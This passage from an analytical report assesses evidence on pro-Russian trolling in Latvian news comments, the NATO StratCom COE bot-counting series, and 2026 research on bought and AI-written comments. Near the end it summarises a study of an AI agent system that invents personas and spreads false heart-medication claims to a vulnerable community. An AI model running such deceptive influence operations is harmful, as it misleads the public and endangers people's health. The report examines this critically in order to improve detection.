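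The descriptions are safer to rely on. They suggest that some older and less educated participants took comments at face value, while most of the others found them unconvincing or uninteresting. Each group had so few people that even this may not hold for the wider population.

### The claim of a long-term effect

Although the researchers found little immediate influence, they conclude that hybrid trolling has an effect over time. When they repeated the interviews after three months, participants had forgotten the arguments but remembered the emotional tone. The researchers judged that people who had at first seemed completely resistant were more vulnerable. NATO StratCom COE says the interviews "proved" that perceptions changed after longer exposure.

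Only the two mixed groups took part in the second interviews, about 16 people in total. The researchers say they saw signs of change in every lifestyle group, but the mixed groups included only about two people from each, counting both languages. The study does not include these participants' scores from either interview.

These participants saw the messages in one session and then lived normally for three months, when they could watch television, read the news and talk to friends, so this was not a controlled test of longer exposure. The mixed groups also saw the messages, so they were not controls in the usual sense. To isolate the messages' effect, the researchers needed similar people who answered the same questions at the same times without seeing the messages. If those people's opinions had moved in the same way, the messages could not have been the cause.

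The researchers partly recognise this, since they say that trolls' influence cannot be evaluated separately from that of other media. They then describe trolling as a catalyst for messages in other media. That may be true, but it is a causal claim that their interviews could not test.

### The tutorial and the recommendations

The study includes a four-step tutorial for ordinary readers. Readers first look for signs of a hybrid troll, such as a comment longer than four lines, irrelevance to the article, open hostility, poor language, or other users calling the author a troll. They then ask the commenter a question and search for copies of the message. If they still suspect a troll, they warn others in a comment and then ignore the troll.

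The signs do not fit the study's five styles of trolling. Bikini and Attachment messages are short, and Wikipedia messages are not hostile. Other users' accusations are unreliable because the Homebodies sometimes mistook ordinary commenters for trolls. Failing to answer a question proves little, because many people post once and leave. The question and the public warning also give the suspected troll some of the attention that readers are supposed to withhold in the last step.

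The tutorial warns that even a comment with all the signs may not come from a hybrid troll. But the researchers report no test of whether the tutorial helps people recognise trolls, or how often it leads them to accuse innocent commenters. The Centre's later summary report, *Social Media as a Tool of Hybrid Warfare* (2016), also has a tutorial on identifying trolls as an annex.

The best-supported recommendation to the media is to check facts before publishing, because the articles that carried Moscow's version of events had far more readers than the comments. Better filters also make sense, since deleting comments clearly reduced what readers saw. Filters would remove abusive and repetitive comments, whether or not anyone had paid for them, but would do little about polite or factual-looking ones.

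Some evidence supports teaching older people about online manipulation and unknown links. The researchers also suggest involving their children, because the Settled participants trusted their children's advice more than warnings on television. This evidence comes from a small number of people, but the training would be useful even without paid trolls.

The researchers also suggest reducing anonymity to restrain the Homebodies. But they also say trolls can invent as many profiles as they need, so registration would mainly restrict ordinary citizens. Their advice that governments unmask trolls has a similar drawback, because the study found no reliable way to tell a paid commenter from a sincere one.

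The study also recommends that governments develop unifying narratives and answer propaganda with jokes instead of official rebuttals. Svetoka repeats both ideas in the Centre's slides and also recommends supporting analytical journalism. The researchers did not test either narratives or jokes on the focus groups, so their data provide no evidence that either would work.

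## How does the study relate to later research on trolls and bots?

The Centre published a summary of the study in 2016, and two of the researchers drew directly on it for a journal article in 2017. The Centre then began using software to count automated accounts on Twitter, and its newest reports cover bought engagement and AI-written comments. None of this later work repeated the Latvian count, and its much larger percentages measure something else. Most of the clues the researchers used to identify trolls are also less useful now that software can write fluent replies.

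### What the Centre's summary kept and lost

NATO StratCom COE's *Social Media as a Tool of Hybrid Warfare*, dated May 2016, summarizes the study. It includes the study's distinction between classic and hybrid trolls, its five styles of message, and its main negative result, that there was no proof of extensive trolling.

The summary omits most of the study's numbers, including the 48 addresses and the 1.45%. It keeps "more than 200 000 comments", but the only share it gives is wrong. The study found that suspected trolls wrote 3.72% of the comments under trolled articles. The summary reports this as "around 4% of all commented articles", which would mean that trolls appeared under one article in 25. The researchers never published the share of articles that were trolled, but those articles drew about 40% of the week's comments, which the summary doesn't mention.

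The criteria also became looser. "A large amount of comments" replaced the threshold of more than 15 comments a week, and the list now included poor spelling in languages other than Russian. NATO StratCom COE warns that these signs alone cannot confirm that someone is a troll. It adds that automated posts are much easier to identify than posts by people, which may help explain what the Centre chose to measure next.

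The summary also includes evidence that was missing from the study. In October 2015 CERT.LV, Latvia's computer security incident response team, presented cases in which commenters on Latvian web portals had posted links to a Russian propaganda page infected with spyware. CERT.LV traced the activity to Turla, a Russian hacker group with known connections to Russian intelligence. The comments were about Ukraine and Russia and appeared within an hour of an article's publication. One commenter had posted 3,000 of them, half with a link to the same infected page.

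This is better evidence of state involvement than anything in the comment analysis, because it depends on where the attack came from rather than on the commenter's opinions. An unwitting reader might share an infected link once or twice, but is very unlikely to share it 1,500 times. NATO StratCom COE notes that the technique was not yet widespread in Latvia. The finding also means that the focus group participants who refused to click on the Attachment message's link for fear of viruses had a good reason, because a link can do harm as soon as someone opens it, whether or not the content is persuasive.

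The same report summarises work by Polish researchers, who examined nearly 4,000 comments from April 2015 on the Facebook, Twitter and YouTube pages of 15 news websites in Poland, Russia and Ukraine. Suspected trolls who wrote in Russian calmed discussions and praised the Russian president. Those who wrote in Ukrainian ridiculed Ukraine's government, and those who wrote in Polish argued that the war was none of Poland's business. Someone making this last argument need not praise Russia, and so could easily fail the Latvian study's test, which required commenters to be consistently pro-Russian. The Polish team also had no confirmed trolls, so its results describe suspects.

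### A more cautious reading of the same data

In a 2017 journal article, Rožukalne and Sedlenieks returned to the 207,707 comments. They called the presence of pro-Russian hybrid trolls "inconclusive" and the trolls' influence on public opinion "highly questionable". The 2016 study, which they co-wrote for NATO StratCom COE, had described the same evidence as "sufficient to prove" that pro-Russian trolling was present.

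The later article uses no new data, so it reinterprets the 2016 study rather than independently checking it. Its interpretation fits the evidence better than the 2016 conclusion does. It also leaves out the focus groups, and with them the claim that trolling changes people's views over time. The authors warn that they may have mistaken ordinary commenters for paid trolls, but parts of the results section still refer to "hired trolls" without that reservation.

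The article gives further reasons to expect little influence. Most suspected trolls commented on only one site or one section of it, and some posted under the same articles as each other, so their messages missed much of the potential audience. Rožukalne and Sedlenieks make an exception for readers who already agree. Some commenters rejected praise of Vladimir Putin but supported the criticism of the European Union, the United States or the Latvian authorities. The focus groups could not show how common this was, because the Risk Index had no score for it. Rožukalne and Sedlenieks also think a much larger volume of comments might have an effect, but doubt it would be worth the money.

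### From reading comments to counting bots

In 2017 the Centre started a quarterly series on automated accounts. The first issue, NATO StratCom COE's *Robotrolling* (2017), covers about 32,000 tweets from March to August that mentioned NATO together with Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania or Poland. A third were in Russian and the rest in English. According to the analysis, 70% of the accounts posting in Russian were mainly automated, and they wrote 84% of the Russian-language messages. In English, 28% of accounts were mainly automated, and they wrote 46% of the messages. Latvia appeared in 2,600 of the Russian-language tweets, and bots posted 85% of these. The main subjects were a military exercise and the arrival of Canadian troops.

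Most of these bots had nothing to do with propaganda, so the numbers are less alarming than they look next to the Latvian study's 1.45%. NATO StratCom COE describes the vast majority of bot activity as apolitical spam and found no large coordinated campaign in the period. The most common type of bot copied headlines from online media. News outlets and institutions that automatically posted links to their own stories also counted as bots.

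NATO StratCom COE's *Robotrolling FAQ* (2017) explains that the series measures "bot-like activity", meaning anything a computer could do, whether a person or an algorithm does the copying and pasting. For example, in the third issue of *Robotrolling* (2018), the algorithm labelled 24 of 26 accounts from the St Petersburg troll factory as bots and the other two as human-run. This test was an advance on the Latvian study, whose researchers had no known trolls on whom to try their criteria. It shows that the algorithm flagged most of a small set of known fake accounts, but not how often it mislabelled ordinary users.

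The shares fell quickly over the next year, according to the second issue of *Robotrolling* (2017) and the first two issues of 2018 (*Robotrolling*, 2018/1, and *Robotrolling*, 2018/2).

| Period | Russian: accounts | Russian: messages | English: accounts | English: messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March–August 2017 | 70% | 84% | 28% | 46% |
| August–October 2017 | 60% | 70% | 39% | 52% |
| November 2017–January 2018 | 42% | 55% | 24% | 31% |
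| February–April 2018 | 38% | 54% | 16% | 21% |
| May–July 2018 | 36% | 49% | 14% | 19% |

Twitter's efforts against misuse explain part of the fall. Manipulation may not have declined by as much, since in the winter of 2017–18 NATO StratCom COE saw fake profiles run by people replace some of the bots. The method also changed. The second issue revised the first issue's figure for the share of English-language accounts that were bots from 28% to 36%, and from spring 2018 the analysts used more detailed categories than bot or human.

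By 2019 the series had added VK, a Russian social network, where the result depended heavily on whether the analysts included posts by groups and pages. NATO StratCom COE's *Robotrolling* (2019) estimates that only 14% of all public messages there about NATO in the region came from recognisably human accounts. Without the posts by groups and pages, bots had written 38% of the remaining messages. In October 2022 the Centre replaced the series with NATO StratCom COE's *Virtual Manipulation Brief*, which also covers Russia's wider messaging about NATO and its online campaigns against Ukraine.

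### Why a bot share is not a troll share

| | The Latvian study | The first *Robotrolling* issue |
|---|---|---|
| Material | All comments submitted to news portals, on any subject | Tweets that mention NATO and one of four countries |
| Period | One week in 2014 | Six months in 2017 |
| Languages | Latvian and Russian | Russian and English |
| Method | Researchers read the comments by hand | Software classified the accounts |
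| Target | People whom Russia might be paying | Accounts that behave like a computer program |
| Share of authors | 0.2% of IP identifiers | 70% of Russian-language accounts, 28% of English-language ones |

The rise from 1.45% to 84% does not show that Russian trolling grew, because the first figure measures trolls and the second measures bots. A Russian sports website that automatically tweets every headline, including one about a NATO team's visit to Riga, would count as a bot in the second figure but not as a troll in the first. Lieutenant-colonel Gotzmann, who politely defended Russia's account of MH17 and tailored comments to each article, was a suspected troll but might well have passed as human on Twitter.

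The percentages are also based on different totals, since the Twitter analysts looked only at a military subject that attracts automated news feeds. The series did not cover Latvian, the language in which suspected trolls had written most of their comments.

The first *Robotrolling* issue, by Rolf Fredheim, does not cite the 2016 study. Fredheim was not on the Latvian team, and he compares his results with research from Indiana University and the University of Oxford. The Latvian study is therefore best seen as the Centre's earlier project on the same problem, not as the source of the later method. The two do overlap in their findings on duplicate messages. The Latvian team searched for identical messages from different addresses and found few pro-Russian ones, whereas Fredheim found dozens of almost identical accounts on Russian-language Twitter posting the same text at the same moment.

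### Later evidence on influence

Researchers can't tell from the number of bots whether anyone believed them. They need to know what particular people saw and what they thought before and after. Gregory Eady and colleagues came close to this in a 2023 *Nature Communications* article, which linked repeated surveys of American Twitter users to the posts in their feeds during the 2016 election. One percent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian influence accounts, and those who saw the most were mainly strong Republicans. The team found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

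That design is much stronger than the Latvian focus groups, and the result supports the Latvian researchers' expectation of weak influence. But the result comes from a different country, platform and kind of campaign, and it predates AI-written posts.

Trolls can also affect a debate without changing any opinions, by driving people out of it. In its 2016 summary, NATO StratCom COE cites an analysis in which Yle Kioski concluded that many Finns had given up arguing online because they saw no point in fighting masses of aggressive comments. Some news organisations respond to trolls by closing their comment sections, which prevents all readers from commenting there. The Latvian study was poorly suited to detecting this effect, because readers who had stopped commenting did not appear in its data.

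### Bought comments and AI-written ones

The Centre's recent experiments avoid the problem of identifying fake accounts by paying for their activity. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports that in autumn 2025 the team published 126 posts on seven social networks and paid commercial sellers to promote them. The sellers used 30,011 fake accounts, which delivered 17,553 comments as well as likes, shares and views. Five weeks later the platforms had removed an average of 50.4% of those accounts, the highest rate since the experiments began. Removal rates ranged from 96% on VK to 4% on TikTok.

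In a separate test with advertisements, the team bought 17,442 comments for €121, or less than one cent each. At that price, buying as many comments as the 48 suspected addresses posted in a week would cost about €21. The comparison is rough because the team bought comments on social networks, not on news portals. The experiment shows how cheap fake comments are and how well platforms remove them, but not how many fake comments states buy. Most of what the commercial bots promoted elsewhere was still cryptocurrency scams and other non-political material.

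For the same report, Cyabra, a company that analyses fake accounts, compared bots from 2018–2023 with more sophisticated accounts from 2024–2025. The older bots posted in bulk, repeated themselves and interacted mostly with each other. The newer accounts use AI to write short comments that suit the topic and tone of a discussion, and place them under posts by journalists, influencers and public figures who already have an audience.

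Cyabra's main example is the online reaction to the Russian drones that entered Polish airspace in September 2025. It classed 22% of 3,622 profiles as inauthentic and says they tried to shift blame away from Russia and undermine trust in Poland's leaders. This estimate has some of the weaknesses of the Latvian one. Cyabra's own analysts checked the results of its models, and nobody outside the company confirmed who ran the accounts. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues present the case as a sign of an emerging pattern, not a full assessment.

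Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia (2026), in *Beyond Spam Bots*, go further and describe a system of AI agents that finds a vulnerable online community, invents characters, writes their posts and adjusts its tactics to the response. In their seven-day example, the system reached more than 85,000 people with false claims about heart medication, and 347 users repeated its arguments. They call this measurable behavioural change, but they report no comparison with a similar community the system didn't target, so the figures are weak evidence of persuasion.

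AI has not replaced older methods everywhere. According to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Scales Up Disinformation Operations With AI, New Report Shows*, the European Union's diplomatic service recorded 540 cases of foreign information manipulation in 2025, and 27% of those it analysed involved AI-generated text, synthetic audio or manipulated video. The true share may be higher because good AI-written text is hard to recognise.

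### Which of the old clues still help?

Most of the Latvian criteria rest on the assumption that a commenter's time costs money, and software removes most of that cost. The characters in Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia's example include a sceptic who raises objections for the others to answer. One program can now play every part, whereas Marat Burkhard's team at the St Petersburg troll factory needed three people.

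A lack of replies is therefore much weaker evidence of a troll than it was. Investigators once relied on it to identify bots as well. A guide on the website of the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) gives DFRLab's working definition, under which an account that comments on or replies to other users' posts is not a bot. Many of the accounts that Cyabra describes would not count as bots under that definition. The study's advice to ask a suspected troll a question also fails, because a program can answer at once and in good Latvian.

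Poorly written Latvian has also lost most of its value as a sign of trolling, because current translation software no longer makes the mistakes that might have given trolls away. Bad spelling may now be as likely to come from a person typing in a hurry as from a foreign operation.

Searching for identical messages still helps detect low-budget operations, which remain common, though pasted text was never a sign that a commenter worked for Russia. The search fails if a program rewords each copy. The threshold of 15 comments a week has a similar weakness, because an operator can divide the work among many accounts that each post very little.

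Both of the Centre's 2026 reports recommend looking at behaviour instead of language. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues advise checking the timing of posts, the links between accounts and whole conversations, while Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia would prioritise detecting coordination over judging individual posts. News portals can do this more easily than their readers because they hold the addresses and exact times of comments. CERT.LV's cases suggest that this approach can work, since the quick reactions and the repeated link formed a pattern that no single comment would have revealed. However, coordination does not prove payment, because volunteers can also agree to post at the same time. The technical link to Turla, not the pattern, connected those comments with Russian intelligence.
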